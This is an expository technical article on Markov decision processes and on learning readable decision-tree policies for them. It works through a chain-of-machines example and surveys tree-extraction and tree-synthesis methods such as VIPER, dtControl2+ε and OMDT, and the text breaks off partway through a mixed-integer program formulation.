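# Decision trees, logical neural networks and graph neural networks as readable policies for Markov decision processes

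## Markov decision processes and what makes a policy readable

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each step, the system is in some state and a decision-maker picks an action. The decision-maker then receives a reward and the system moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The model dates from the 1950s and underlies reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by trial and error. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and solving an MDP means finding a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time.

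Standard solvers return that policy as a table with one row per state, or as a neural network. Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025) point out in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* that the table is often far too large for people or machines to analyse further, and that neural networks remain hard to analyse despite progress in verifying them. Researchers have proposed other forms. A decision tree chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no tests. The neurons of a logical neural network (LNN) are weighted versions of "and", "or" and "not". A graph neural network (GNN) computes over objects and the links between them, so one network can handle problems of different sizes. How much any of these improves on the table depends on what a person must be able to do with a policy for it to count as readable, and on how much of the problem the learned form itself solves.

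### States, rewards and policies

An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward R(s, a), and usually a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its original value, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Without discounting, that sum would be infinite and many policies would tie.

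The value of a policy in a state is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state onwards. There is always a policy that achieves the best possible value by assigning one fixed action to each state, so using the history or choosing actions at random cannot improve on it. A table listing an action for each state is therefore enough to describe an optimal policy.

### Fourteen machines in a chain

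In this example, an operator maintains a chain of fourteen machines, numbered from the top. Each machine is up or down, and a machine works only if it and every machine above it are up. At each step the operator reboots one machine. The reboot always succeeds, machines that are up stay up, and the reward is the number of machines working after the reboot.

This is a simplified version of the SysAdmin problem, the running example in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2011). In SysAdmin, machines also fail at random, and one failure sharply raises the chance that a neighbour fails. *Partitioned Linear Programming Approximations for MDPs* (2012) describes the network problem as a standard test of how MDP algorithms scale. It is a useful test because the number of states grows exponentially, with m machines having 2 to the power m combinations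 of up and down. Fourteen machines give 16,384 states, which a laptop handles easily, while thirty-four give about 17 billion.

Suppose machines 5 and 10 are down and γ is 0.9. If the operator reboots machine 5 first, machines 1 to 9 work, for a reward of 9. The operator then reboots machine 10, and all fourteen machines work from then on. The rewards from that point are worth 14/(1 − 0.9) = 140, but they start one step later, so the plan is worth 9 + 0.9 × 140 = 135. If the operator reboots machine 10 first, only machines 1 to 4 work, because machine 5 still blocks everything below it. Rebooting machine 5 next brings all fourteen back, so this plan is worth 4 + 0.9 × 140 = 130.

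In general, the optimal action is to reboot the down machine nearest the top, as a counting argument shows. The number of working machines equals the position of the topmost down machine minus one, or 14 if every machine is up. Suppose the down machines are listed from the top. After t reboots, the operator has repaired at most t of them, so at least one of the first t + 1 on the list is still down. The reward at that step therefore cannot exceed the position of the (t + 1)th machine on the list, minus one. Rebooting from the top achieves this maximum at every step, so no other policy can do better, whatever the discount factor. Any other first reboot immediately gives a lower reward, because the topmost down machine still blocks the chain. All actions tie only when every machine is up. The proof assumes no random failures. In SysAdmin, the list of down machines can grow, so a proof would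 have to account for the failure probabilities.

The best action depends only on the topmost down machine, while the optimal value depends only on the other down machines, because the first reboot brings the topmost one back up. For example, the state with machines 5 and 10 down and the state with machines 1 and 10 down both have a value of 135. This matters for readability because a person can remember the policy in one sentence and still need a calculation to get the optimal values.

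### Solving by values

Most solvers work through the values all the same. In the best policy, the value of a state equals the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted value of what follows:

V(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) }

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. This is the Bellman equation. Value iteration turns it into a procedure. Start with a guess, say zero everywhere, compute the right-hand side for every state, take the results as the new guess, and repeat. Each sweep shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ. For the state with 5 and 10 down, the successive values are 9, 21.6, 32.94 and so on, and they come within 1 of the true 135 at the 47th sweep. The greedy policy, which picks the maximizing action under the current values, is right from the start in this problem, because the reboot with the largest immediate reward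 is also the best one in the long run. In most MDPs the two differ, and the sweeps are what reveals it.

Linear programming offers another way in. Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2019), in *Large-Scale Markov Decision Problems via the Linear Programming Dual*, trace value iteration to Bellman in 1957 and the linear program to Manne in 1960. The primal program treats the value of each state as an unknown number:

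minimize Σ p₀(s) V(s), subject to V(s) ≥ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every s and a

Here p₀(s) is the probability of starting in state s. Minimizing the sum gives the optimal values, at least for states where p₀(s) > 0. This works even though the aim is to collect reward, because any set of values that satisfies all the constraints is at or above the optimal values, and the optimal values themselves satisfy the constraints.

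In the chain, when every machine is up, the constraint is V ≥ 14 + 0.9V, so V is at least 140. When one machine is down, repairing it leads immediately to the same stream of rewards, so the lower bound is again 140. When machines 5 and 10 are down, the constraint for rebooting machine 5 requires V to be at least 135, and the one for rebooting machine 10 requires at least 130. The smallest V that satisfies both is 135. The first constraint is then tight, and the second has a slack of 5, which is the value lost by rebooting machine 10 first.

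### Solving by occupancies

Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal total. The dual of this one has an unknown x(s, a) for each pair of state and action:

maximize Σ x(s, a) R(s, a), subject to Σ x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′) for every s, with every x(s, a) ≥ 0

The left-hand sum in the constraint runs over the actions available in s, and the right-hand sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′ that might lead to s. The unknowns x(s, a) form the occupancy measure. Each is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s, where a visit at the start counts as 1, a visit one step later as γ, and so on. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) interprets the constraint as a balance of flows, in which the flow out of a state must equal the flow into it from the starting distribution and from earlier states.

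Suppose the chain starts with machines 5 and 10 down, and the operator works from the top and always takes the same action once every machine is up. The occupancy measure then has only three positive entries.

| Machines down | Reboot | Discounted visits | Reward per visit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 10 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.9 | 14 | 12.6 |
| none | any one machine | 8.1 | 14 | 113.4 |
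| Total | | 10 | | 135 |

The visits add up to 10, which is 1/(1 − γ), as they must for any policy. The flow also balances. For example, the state with everything up receives 0.9 × (0.9 + 8.1) = 8.1.

Dividing each x(s, a) in an occupancy measure by the total for its state gives the policy's probability of taking a in s. If every state has some chance of being the starting state, policies and occupancy measures match one to one, a theorem from Puterman's textbook on MDPs that *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2024) restates. Otherwise, some states may never be visited. In the table above, only three of the 16,384 states are visited, so the occupancy measure doesn't determine the action in the other 16,381.

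The set of feasible occupancy measures is also a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, as *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. A linear objective always has a maximum at one of the polytope's corners, which correspond to policies that never randomize. The dual makes it easier to restrict the policy because it has a variable for every action in every state, and setting that variable to zero forbids the action. The primal program contains only the values of states, so it has no variables for expressing a requirement such as "take the same action in these two states".

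### What counts as readable

Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that interpretability has no agreed meaning, and that a claim about it means little until someone defines the term. He distinguished three kinds of transparency, which apply to the whole model, its parts and its training algorithm.

Simulatability applies to the whole model and requires that a person can work from the input through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. For a policy, that means working out the action by hand. Lipton noted that there may be two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and one on the length of a single calculation, because a large model can still need only a short calculation. The table for the machine chain is an extreme case, since looking up one row takes seconds but nobody can read 16,384 rows and understand the policy as a whole.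 Large decision trees have the same problem to a lesser degree, because any single path stays short while the tree grows. Lipton concluded that trees, rule lists and linear models are not inherently readable, and that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

What counts as "reasonable" is a matter of choice. In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer (2023) chose trees of depth 3 but granted that the exact limit is debatable. Such a tree has at most seven tests and eight leaves, so it can prescribe at most eight distinct actions, too few for the fourteen reboots that the chain can require. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) also caps the depth of its trees to keep them simulatable. Whether people can follow a policy of a given size is an empirical question.

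Lipton's decomposability criterion requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning of its own. A test such as "is machine 5 down?" meets it, but a test on the 37th output of a hidden layer does not, however short the tree. The criterion rules out models that rely on anonymous or heavily engineered features, which will matter wherever a learned network supplies the inputs to a simple-looking rule.

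Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense, means that we can prove that the training procedure converges, and to what. Value iteration and linear programming have this property, but deep network training does not. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* instead applies the term to the path from input to output, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) nests the criteria, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton's separation of the criteria is more useful for policies, because a small tree from one lucky training run is easy to follow by hand even though nobody can say whether a much better tree of the same size exists.

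Lipton was writing mainly about supervised learning, where a model maps one input to one output. A policy acts repeatedly, and each action affects which states come next. Someone who can compute the action in every state still needs the transition probabilities to predict which states the policy will lead to. This is easy in the chain, but when failures spread at random, even a one-line rule could have consequences that nobody would work out by hand.

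### Readable in itself, or explained afterwards

A model that is readable in itself also differs from an opaque model with an explanation attached. Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that the second is a poor substitute for the first. Such an explanation is a separate model that imitates the opaque one, and it cannot be completely faithful, because a completely faithful copy would make the original unnecessary. It may also reach the same outputs using different features. In her example of criminal risk scoring, age and criminal history correlate with race in the data she worked with, so an explanation that mentions race could match the predictions of a model that never uses it. For a policy, disagreements also accumulate over successive actions. If an explanation matched the policy 90% of the time and disagreements were independent,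 it would match ten consecutive actions only about 35% of the time.

Lipton noted that explaining an opaque model afterwards doesn't reduce its performance, because the model stays as it is. He warned that such explanations can mislead, but also that insisting on transparency can mean giving up predictive power for no good reason. Rudin disputes that this trade-off is general, and reports that simple models usually do about as well as complex ones when the data is structured and the features are meaningful. Her evidence comes from prediction problems such as recidivism and failures in New York's electrical grid, so it doesn't settle how much reward a simple policy loses in an MDP.

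A tree fitted to a neural network's choices can fall on either side of Rudin's distinction, depending on how it is used. If the tree runs the machines, it is the policy and is judged by the reward it collects, so its disagreements with the network don't matter in themselves. If the network keeps running the machines and the tree only describes its choices, the tree is an explanation and every disagreement is an error. The literature doesn't always separate these two uses. For example, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) puts both surrogate models of opaque agents and policies learned directly in readable form under "interpretable policy".

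### Three roles for a learner

A tree, an LNN or a GNN can be used at different stages of solving an MDP, and claims that one of them "solves" MDPs often leave the stage unclear.

The most modest role for a learner is to rewrite an existing policy. A solver produces the policy, and the learner finds a tree or a set of rules that reproduces it exactly or nearly. Andriushchenko and colleagues call this policy mapping. For example, when Vos and Verwer compared two methods that copy a teacher into a tree, they first ran value iteration on each MDP to obtain the teacher. The teacher can also be a network trained by reinforcement learning. Either way, the learner does not make the MDP easier to solve. If the state space is too large for value iteration, value iteration cannot produce a policy for the tree to copy.

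A more ambitious use of the readable form is to restrict the solver's search to policies that have that form. This is called policy synthesis, and the task might be to find the best policy among all trees of depth 2. Andriushchenko and colleagues illustrate it with a maze in which a robot has to reach an exit while its moves sometimes slip. The optimal policy takes 12.8 steps on average, and the smallest tree that expresses it has depth 4. The best policy that fits in a tree of depth 2 takes 13.3 steps. Copying the optimal policy would not have found this one, because it is a different policy that avoids an awkward staircase of cells on the optimal route. The search can also find a smaller tree with no loss of reward. Their experiments found optimal policies that fit in a tree of depth 2, while the equally good policy from the standard solver did not fit in one of depth 5.

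Requiring the policy to be a deterministic tree makes the optimization harder. Averaging the occupancy measures of two trees generally yields a policy that randomizes between them, which no deterministic tree can express. The feasible set is therefore no longer convex, as it was in the dual program, and the solver has to search among separate trees.

A restricted class may exclude every optimal policy, so comparing policies requires a scale for the lost return. Vos and Verwer use normalized return, which is 0 for a uniformly random policy and 1 for an unrestricted optimal policy. On the chain, with 5 and 10 down, choosing reboots at random gives a return of about 74. Rebooting 10 first and then 5 gives 130, compared with the optimal 135, so its normalized return is (130 − 74)/(135 − 74), or about 0.92, although it collects 96% of the optimal reward. A small tree can use only a few actions,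 so it may do worse than the random policy and score below 0.

Finally, reinforcement learning can train the learner directly. The program acts, observes rewards and next states, and adjusts the tests of the tree or the weights of the network to collect more reward. This requires no solved policy or written transition probabilities, only a simulator. The learner and its training algorithm together form the solver back-end, the component that produces the policy once someone has stated the problem. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, notes that these algorithms can settle on a suboptimal policy without any sign that they have done so, and that exact dynamic programming generally matches or beats them in his simulations wherever it can run. It can run on fourteen machines, so a tree trained by trial and error would be worth using there only if it were easier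 to read than the table. With thirty-four machines, the table would need 17 billion rows, so readability would no longer be the only reason to use a tree.

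## Copying a known policy into a decision tree

A decision-tree policy is a binary tree with a test at each inner node and an action at each leaf. Most tests compare one state variable with a constant, such as x ≤ 2, where x is a robot's horizontal position. To find the action for a state, a person starts at the root, answers its test, follows the matching branch and repeats this until reaching a leaf. This only works if states consist of named variables, because a state identified only by its row number in a table has no variables to test.

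The machine chain has fourteen such variables, one per machine. A tree can test whether machine 1 is down, then machine 2, and so on to machine 13. Each "yes" leads to a leaf that reboots that machine. The last "no" leads to "reboot machine 14", which is correct if machine 14 is down and harmless if every machine is up. The tree's 27 nodes (13 tests and 14 leaves) replace 16,384 rows.

### Growing the tree

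Finding the smallest tree that reproduces a policy's table of states and actions is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Practical tools instead build the tree greedily from the table. If all rows have the same action, they make a leaf with that action. Otherwise they pick the test that best separates the actions, split the rows in two and repeat on each part. The standard tree learners CART, ID3 and C4.5 all work this way (Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2025, *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams*).

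To compare tests, the algorithm needs a measure of how mixed the actions are. A common one is Shannon's entropy:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of rows with action a. The entropy is 0 when all rows have the same action and 1 bit when two actions each make up half the rows. The information gain of a test is the entropy before the split minus the average entropy after it, with each part weighted by its number of rows.

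The chain's table has an entropy of almost exactly 2 bits. A test on machine 1 gains 1 bit, because the rows with machine 1 down all have the same action. A test on machine 2 gains half a bit, a test on machine 3 a quarter, and so on. The algorithm therefore puts machine 1 at the root. It then repeats the calculation on the remaining rows, which puts machine 2 next, and continues this way until it has built the 27-node tree.

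However, the method chooses each split without considering later ones. If the right action depended on whether machines 1 and 2 were in the same state, testing either machine alone would not help separate the actions, and the algorithm could easily start with an irrelevant test. Andriushchenko and colleagues search systematically for small trees and report trees up to 20 times smaller on models with up to 10,000 states.

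### Why an exact copy can be huge

Tools that turn a controller into a decision tree keep splitting until the tree matches every row of the controller's table, since one missing case can make the controller unsafe. Tree learners for prediction usually stop before they fit every example, because some examples are noise. The controller tools don't stop early, so their trees also reproduce every arbitrary choice in the table.

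In the chain, all actions tie when every machine is up. If the solver happened to write "reboot machine 1" in that row, the tree would need an extra test to separate this state from the one where only machine 14 is down, and it would grow from 27 nodes to 29. That growth comes from a single tie, and many MDPs have ties in thousands of states. Storm, a widely used solver for such models, exports only one action per state, so a program that copies its table has no information about the ties. An equally good policy that broke the ties differently might fit in a much smaller tree.

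An exact copy must also be right in states that the table covers but the policy never reaches from the actual start. Trees also have to repeat a group of tests in every branch that needs it, because branches never rejoin. Chakraborty and colleagues' predicate decision diagrams let branches merge, and they were as small as the trees or smaller in half of the cases. The gain is uneven because the diagrams must apply their tests in one fixed order, which can add nodes.

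The main tools for copying a policy exactly are dtControl (2020) and its successor dtControl2 (2021). dtControl2 takes a finished policy and learns a tree that is correct in every state. To save nodes, it can use tests that combine several variables, and experts can supply templates for tests. It also accepts permissive policies, which allow several actions in a state, and chooses whichever allowed action lets more states share a leaf. Storm gives only one action per state, so dtControl2 has no alternatives to choose from. For one mutual exclusion protocol, in which five processes compete for a shared resource, dtControl2 produced a tree of 171,373 nodes.

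### Allowing a tolerance

Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026), in *dtControl2+ε*, extended the tool so that the user can set how much value the tree may lose. If V is the optimal value of the initial state and V_T is the value that the tree achieves from there, the tree must satisfy

|V_T − V| ≤ ε

When the aim is to reach a goal, the value is the probability of reaching it, so ε = 0.01 allows that probability to drop by at most one percentage point. With ε = 0, the tree must still be optimal from the initial state, but it no longer has to copy a particular policy.

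The tool first calls Storm to build and solve the MDP, then adds alternative actions to the resulting table. It allows any action that has the optimal value and also brings the system closer to the goal with some probability. The second condition rules out policies that loop forever. Suppose two states each offer one action that leads to the goal and another that leads to the other state. All four actions have value 1, because the policy can still go to the goal later. But a policy that takes the detour in both states never reaches the goal and has value 0. Where all actions in a state have equal value, the tool can also enter "choose at random", which avoids such loops because a random choice eventually makes progress.

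Next, the tool deletes rows for states where the choice of action doesn't matter. These include states that allow every action, states that no policy in the table reaches from the start, and states from which the system arrives at the same later state whatever it does. The tool also deletes states whose agency, the difference between the best and the worst probability of reaching the goal from there, is below ε. Kinská and colleagues prove that any policy consistent with the remaining rows stays within ε of the optimum. On average, fewer than 1% of the rows remain.

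The tool then grows a tree from these rows. It takes some of its tests from the conditions in the model's source code, so an expert doesn't have to write templates. It can also stop splitting while a leaf still mixes several actions, or collapse two leaves into one. These shortcuts may move the tree's value outside the tolerance, so Storm computes the value of the resulting trees. If early stopping has changed the value too much, the tool lowers the early-stopping threshold and tries again. After at most six rounds, it no longer stops early.

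In one example, a robot has to reach a repair site on a hillside, with a 10% chance of sliding south at every move. dtControl2 needs 33 nodes to copy the optimal policy. Dropping irrelevant states reduces the tree to 21 nodes with no loss of value, and a tolerance of 0.001 reduces it to five. The five-node tree sends the robot up to the top edge, then right to the border, then down. This route is slightly worse than optimal because the robot can slide into an obstacle on the way up.

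The table below gives tree sizes for this example and three case studies. It includes dtNESt, a local search method built on top of learned trees (Andriushchenko, Ceska and colleagues, 2025, *Symbiotic Local Search for Small Decision Tree Policies in MDPs*).

| Model | dtControl2 | dtNESt | dtControl2+ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a hillside | 33 | – | 21 at ε = 0, 5 at ε = 0.001 |
| Mutual exclusion, 5 processes | 171,373 | – | 1 |
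| Two stations sharing a bus | 125 | 25 | 5 at ε = 0.000001, 3 at ε = 0.01 |
| Token protocol, 10 processes | 1,317 | 719 | no decisions left |

Kinská and colleagues ran the tool on 38 benchmarks, most of them with between 40,000 and 500,000 states. They count a tree as explainable if it has at most 15 nodes. Taking the smallest result from twelve configurations, they obtained 15 such trees at ε = 0, 28 at ε = 0.000001 and 30 at ε = 0.01. Some of the increase from 15 to 28 may be due to numerical instability, which prevented the tool from handling certain benchmarks at ε = 0. The tool's trees were always smaller than dtControl2's, and more than a hundred times smaller on 12 benchmarks.

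Some of the most striking reductions reflect the benchmark more than the tool's ability to compress a policy. In the token protocol, the system stabilizes with probability 1 whatever the scheduler does, so there is no decision to explain. This is useful to know about the protocol, but the reduction doesn't show that the tool can simplify a hard policy.

The single-node trees, which the tool found for 18 benchmarks at ε = 0.01, can also be misleading. Such a tree names one action, and wherever that action is unavailable, the system picks an available one at random. A reader who ignores this random rule can miss most of what makes the policy work. In *1–2–3–Go!*, Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) tested random policies on the mutual exclusion protocol, again with five processes. Choosing at random at every step reached the goal with probability 1, while policies that fixed one arbitrary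 action for each state reached it only 4% of the time on average.

The guarantee also covers only the initial state. Suppose the machine chain always starts with machines 5 and 10 down. A three-node tree that reboots machine 5 if it is down, and machine 10 otherwise, is then optimal. If only machine 1 were down, the same tree would reboot machine 10 forever and collect no reward, while the optimal policy would get 140. The tree is therefore a poor description of how to maintain the chain, even though it is optimal from the original start. A single leaf that always reboots machine 5 would get 90 instead of 135 from that start, so the user would have to accept ε = 45 to use it.

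An absolute tolerance ε is of little use when the probabilities are small. If even the best policy reaches the goal with a probability below ε, every tree satisfies the bound, and the tool's pruning step returns a trivial one. For goals that need memory, such as picking up a package and then delivering it, the tree has to test a memory state that Storm identifies only by an arbitrary number. Kinská and colleagues concede that such a test has hardly any interpretable meaning, so the tree fails Lipton's decomposability criterion however small it is.

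### Copying a neural network

dtControl2+ε needs a model that Storm can build and solve. When the teacher is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, there may be no table at all, only a program that returns an action for any state it receives. The obvious approach is to record the teacher at work and fit a tree to the recording. But the tree makes mistakes, its mistakes lead to states that the teacher never visited, and the recording has no examples of what to do there.

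DAgger, an imitation learning algorithm from 2011, solves this by collecting states from the student's own behaviour and asking the teacher what it would have done in them. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adapted the idea to decision trees in an algorithm called VIPER. It uses the teacher's Q-values, where Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following the teacher afterwards. V(s) is the same quantity when the teacher also chooses the first action. VIPER repeats four steps:

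1. Run the current tree for a number of episodes and record the states it visits. In the first round, run the teacher instead.
2. Label each of these states with the teacher's action, and add the pairs to those from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from the pool, choosing each pair with a probability proportional to V(s) − min Q(s, a), where the minimum is over the actions.
4. Fit a new tree to the training set with CART.

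After the last round, VIPER returns whichever tree performed best. *MAVIPER* (2022) notes that the teacher can come from any single-agent reinforcement learning algorithm. If the teacher supplies only action probabilities, VIPER uses their logarithms as Q-values.

DAgger has no equivalent of the third step, so it counts every disagreement with the teacher equally, while VIPER concentrates on states where a wrong action could lose a lot of value. In the machine chain with γ = 0.9, the worst action is to reboot a machine that is already up, which wastes a step. If only machine 1 is down, the value of this action is 14 lower than that of the best action, because nothing works in the meantime. If only machine 10 is down, the difference is 5. VIPER would therefore draw the first state almost three times as often as the second if the tree had visited both equally often. When every machine is up,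 the weight is 0 and VIPER never draws the state, so the tie that added two nodes to the exact copy does no harm. One of the weightings in dtControl2+ε uses the same difference between the best and worst action.

Bastani and colleagues give a small example in which counting every disagreement with the teacher equally favors the worse student. An agent moves along a line of states for at most T steps. It can earn a reward of T by turning off the line near the left end, or slightly less than T by going all the way to the right. A student that always goes left agrees with the teacher everywhere except at the turn, but earns nothing. One that always goes right earns nearly the maximum, despite disagreeing with the teacher almost everywhere. DAgger's measure ranks the left-going student higher, while the weighted measure ranks the right-going student higher.

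"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" also proves a bound for Q-DAgger, which is DAgger with the weighted loss. The student falls short of the teacher by at most about T times the training loss. DAgger's bound has an additional factor u, the most reward that a single wrong action can lose. If one mistake ends the episode, u can grow in proportion to T, and DAgger's bound then grows with T². This comparison overstates Q-DAgger's advantage, because the weighted loss already includes the reward lost through errors. Q-DAgger's bound improves on DAgger's when the student is accurate in the critical states. The proof requires a convex loss, which decision trees don't have, so VIPER is a heuristic without this guarantee.

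In experiments on the Atari game Pong, with a state of seven numbers instead of the screen image, the weighting greatly reduced the size of the tree needed. VIPER matched the teacher's perfect score of 21 with 769 nodes, while DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. A three-node tree earned a perfect score at balancing a pole on a moving cart. For a simulated running robot called half-cheetah, a tree of 9,757 nodes scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

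Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that a program could verify, and a 769-node tree is too large for a person to understand as a whole. The method has a more basic weakness when a person needs a small tree. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that a tree that approximates the expert badly also performs badly as a policy, and Vos and Verwer found that such copies are suboptimal under a size limit.

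### Learning on small instances

Both kinds of copying need a teacher for the exact problem, so neither works for a chain too long to solve. Azeem and colleagues instead copy policies for smaller versions of the same problem. Their method, 1-2-3-Go, applies to parameterized MDPs, families of MDPs whose size depends on a parameter such as the number of machines.

The method selects one or more instances small enough to solve, and Storm computes an optimal policy for each. The method pools the state-action pairs from these policies, leaving out goal states and states that the optimal policy never reaches. It then grows a single tree greedily until no further split is possible. If the policies for two instances choose different actions for the same state, the leaf takes the more frequent one. The tree applies unchanged to larger instances, because its tests still make sense when a variable takes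 larger values or there are more variables.

The introductory example is a row of blocks with two positions each. In the first position, action *a* moves forward and action *b* does nothing. In the second position, *a* goes back and *b* leaves the block, with a 50% chance of falling into a trap. A tree learned from the smallest instance takes *b* in the second position and *a* everywhere else. This tree has three nodes and is optimal for any number of blocks, while the policy table has 2k + 3 rows for k + 1 blocks.

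Solvers usually number the available actions, and the same number can refer to different actions in models of different sizes. With three dining philosophers, who share forks around a table, action 3 might mean that the first philosopher eats, while with four it might mean that the fourth philosopher thinks. For this transfer, Azeem and colleagues therefore give every action a name that stays the same at every size.

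In tests on 21 combinations of model, goal and parameter, the method came close to the optimum in 13. Learning the tree usually took less than five seconds. The table shows two of the successes and four of the failures. "Unknown" means that Storm could not solve the instance within an hour and 8 GB of memory.

| Model and goal | Learned on | Applied to | Optimum | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dining philosophers, maximize chance of eating | 4 philosophers | 34 | unknown (1 with 21) | 1 |
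| Mars rovers, maximize chance of reaching the goal | n = 1 | n = 55,000 | unknown (0.20 at n = 21,000) | 0.20 |
| Shared network, maximize chance that all stations send without a collision | 2 and 3 stations | 5 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Consensus protocol, maximize chance of disagreement | 2 and 3 processes | 7 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Pac-Man, minimize chance of a crash | 5 steps | 25 steps | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Mars rovers with changed probabilities, same goal | x = 0.01 | x = 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.20 |

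For the largest instances, nobody knows how far the tree is from the optimum. Azeem and colleagues rely on its value matching the optimum at every size that Storm can solve. They can still measure the tree's value on these instances, because fixing the policy removes all choices from the MDP and leaves a Markov chain, which is easier to analyse. For the philosophers, that value is 1, the highest possible probability, so the tree must be optimal.

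The tree fails partly because it has no tests for components that were absent from the small instances. On the shared network, this does no harm when only one station has to succeed, and a tree learned on two and three stations matched the optimum with five. When all stations have to succeed, the tree ignores the added ones, and it did worse than policies chosen at random, which averaged 0.24. It also fell short with three stations (0.52 against an optimum of 0.86), a size it was learned on, so unfamiliar components cannot be the whole explanation.

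In Pac-Man, knowing how to survive five steps isn't enough to know how to survive 25. In the second rover test, the transition probabilities changed while the states stayed the same. This changed the best policy, but a tree that tests only state variables still gives the same actions.

The method would fail on the machine chain in the same way as on the shared network. A tree learned on three machines would test machine 1, then machine 2, and otherwise reboot machine 3. On the chain of fourteen with only machine 10 down, it would reboot machine 3 forever and get 90 instead of 140. The rule "reboot the topmost machine that is down" is the same for every length, but a tree whose tests and leaves each name one machine needs another test and leaf for every machine added.

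## Searching for the best decision tree of limited size

A tree that copies the optimal policy has to be as complex as that policy. Policy synthesis instead fixes the size of the tree and then searches for the policy that collects the most reward within that limit. In the slippery maze of Andriushchenko and colleagues, the best tree of depth 2 takes 13.3 steps on average, while the optimal policy takes 12.8 but needs a tree of depth 4.

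In one cell, the depth-2 tree sends the robot right, into a wall. The robot usually stays where it is, but each move has a 10% chance of taking it to an unintended neighbouring cell, so it sometimes slips into the cell above and continues from there. With only four leaves, the tree cannot give every cell its best action. It avoids the awkward staircase of cells on the optimal route, but gives bad actions to cells inside the staircase.

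Such trees are hard to find because there are so many candidates. In a 5 × 5 maze with four moves, there are eight useful tests, four on each coordinate. A full tree of depth 2 has three tests and four leaves, which gives 8³ × 4⁴ = 131,072 combinations, few enough to try them all. A full tree of depth 3 has seven tests and eight leaves, which gives 8⁷ × 4⁸, or about 137 billion.

### Why the search is hard

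Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that finding the best tree of a given shape is NP-hard. Their proof starts from exact cover, a standard hard problem in which one is given a collection of three-element sets and must decide whether some of them can be chosen so that every element belongs to exactly one chosen set. They turn this problem into an MDP with one state per element. Each state has its own correct action, which leads towards the goal, and every other action leads to a dead end, so a successful tree has to tell all the states apart. Its tests can check whether the state belongs to a particular three-element set or whether it is one particular state. With n elements, a tree of depth n/3 + 2 succeeds if and only if the exact cover problem has a solution. An efficient way to find the best tree would therefore solve exact cover efficiently, which nobody knows how to do.

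*Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues, 2021) shows that finding the best tree policy is hard even when the decision-maker acts only once. In that case, each state corresponds to an example in a data set, each action to a label, and the cost of an action to the penalty for giving the example that label. The problem is then the same as finding the best classification tree, which is NP-hard.

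With a single decision, the only hard part is choosing the tests. Once the tests are fixed, the best action for each leaf is the one with the lowest total cost over the leaf's states. With two or more decisions, even choosing the actions for a given tree can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément and colleagues cite a proof of this for problems where the only choice is when to stop.

Ordinary MDP methods rely on choosing the action in each state separately. A tree prevents this because all the states in a leaf share one action. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that the best tree policy may therefore depend on where the system starts and on what has happened so far. An unrestricted MDP always has an optimal policy that depends on neither.

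In the machine chain, remembering the last action can increase a tree's reward. Suppose machines 5 and 10 are down, γ is 0.9 and the tree is a single leaf. A leaf that always reboots machine 5 has a value of 90. A leaf that chooses between machines 5 and 10 by a coin flip at every step has a value of about 126. A leaf that remembers its last action can reboot machine 5 and then machine 10, which gives the optimal value of 135. The methods in this section look for trees without memory. This can lower the reward, but a person then needs only the current state to apply the tree, or the state and the time if the tree changes between periods.

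### One program for the MDP and the tree

In OMDT (Optimal MDP Decision Trees), Vos and Verwer formulate the whole search as a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. It keeps the objective and flow constraints of the dual program for occupancies and adds constraints that restrict the policy to a tree of a given depth.

Each inner node m must have exactly one test. The variable b(m, k) is 1 if node m uses test k and 0 otherwise, so

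Σ b(m, k) = 1, summed over all tests k

The chosen tests route every state through the tree. The variable d(s, m) is 0 if state s would go left at node m and 1 if it would go right:

d(s, m) = Σ side(s, k) b(m, k), summed over all tests k

Here side(s, k) is 0 or 1, depending on which side of test k state s falls on. The program computes these constants in advance, so the tests can be of any kind as long as they are listed beforehand.

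Each leaf t must have exactly one action. The variable c(t, a) is 1 if leaf t prescribes action a:

Σ c(t, a) = 1, summed over all actions a

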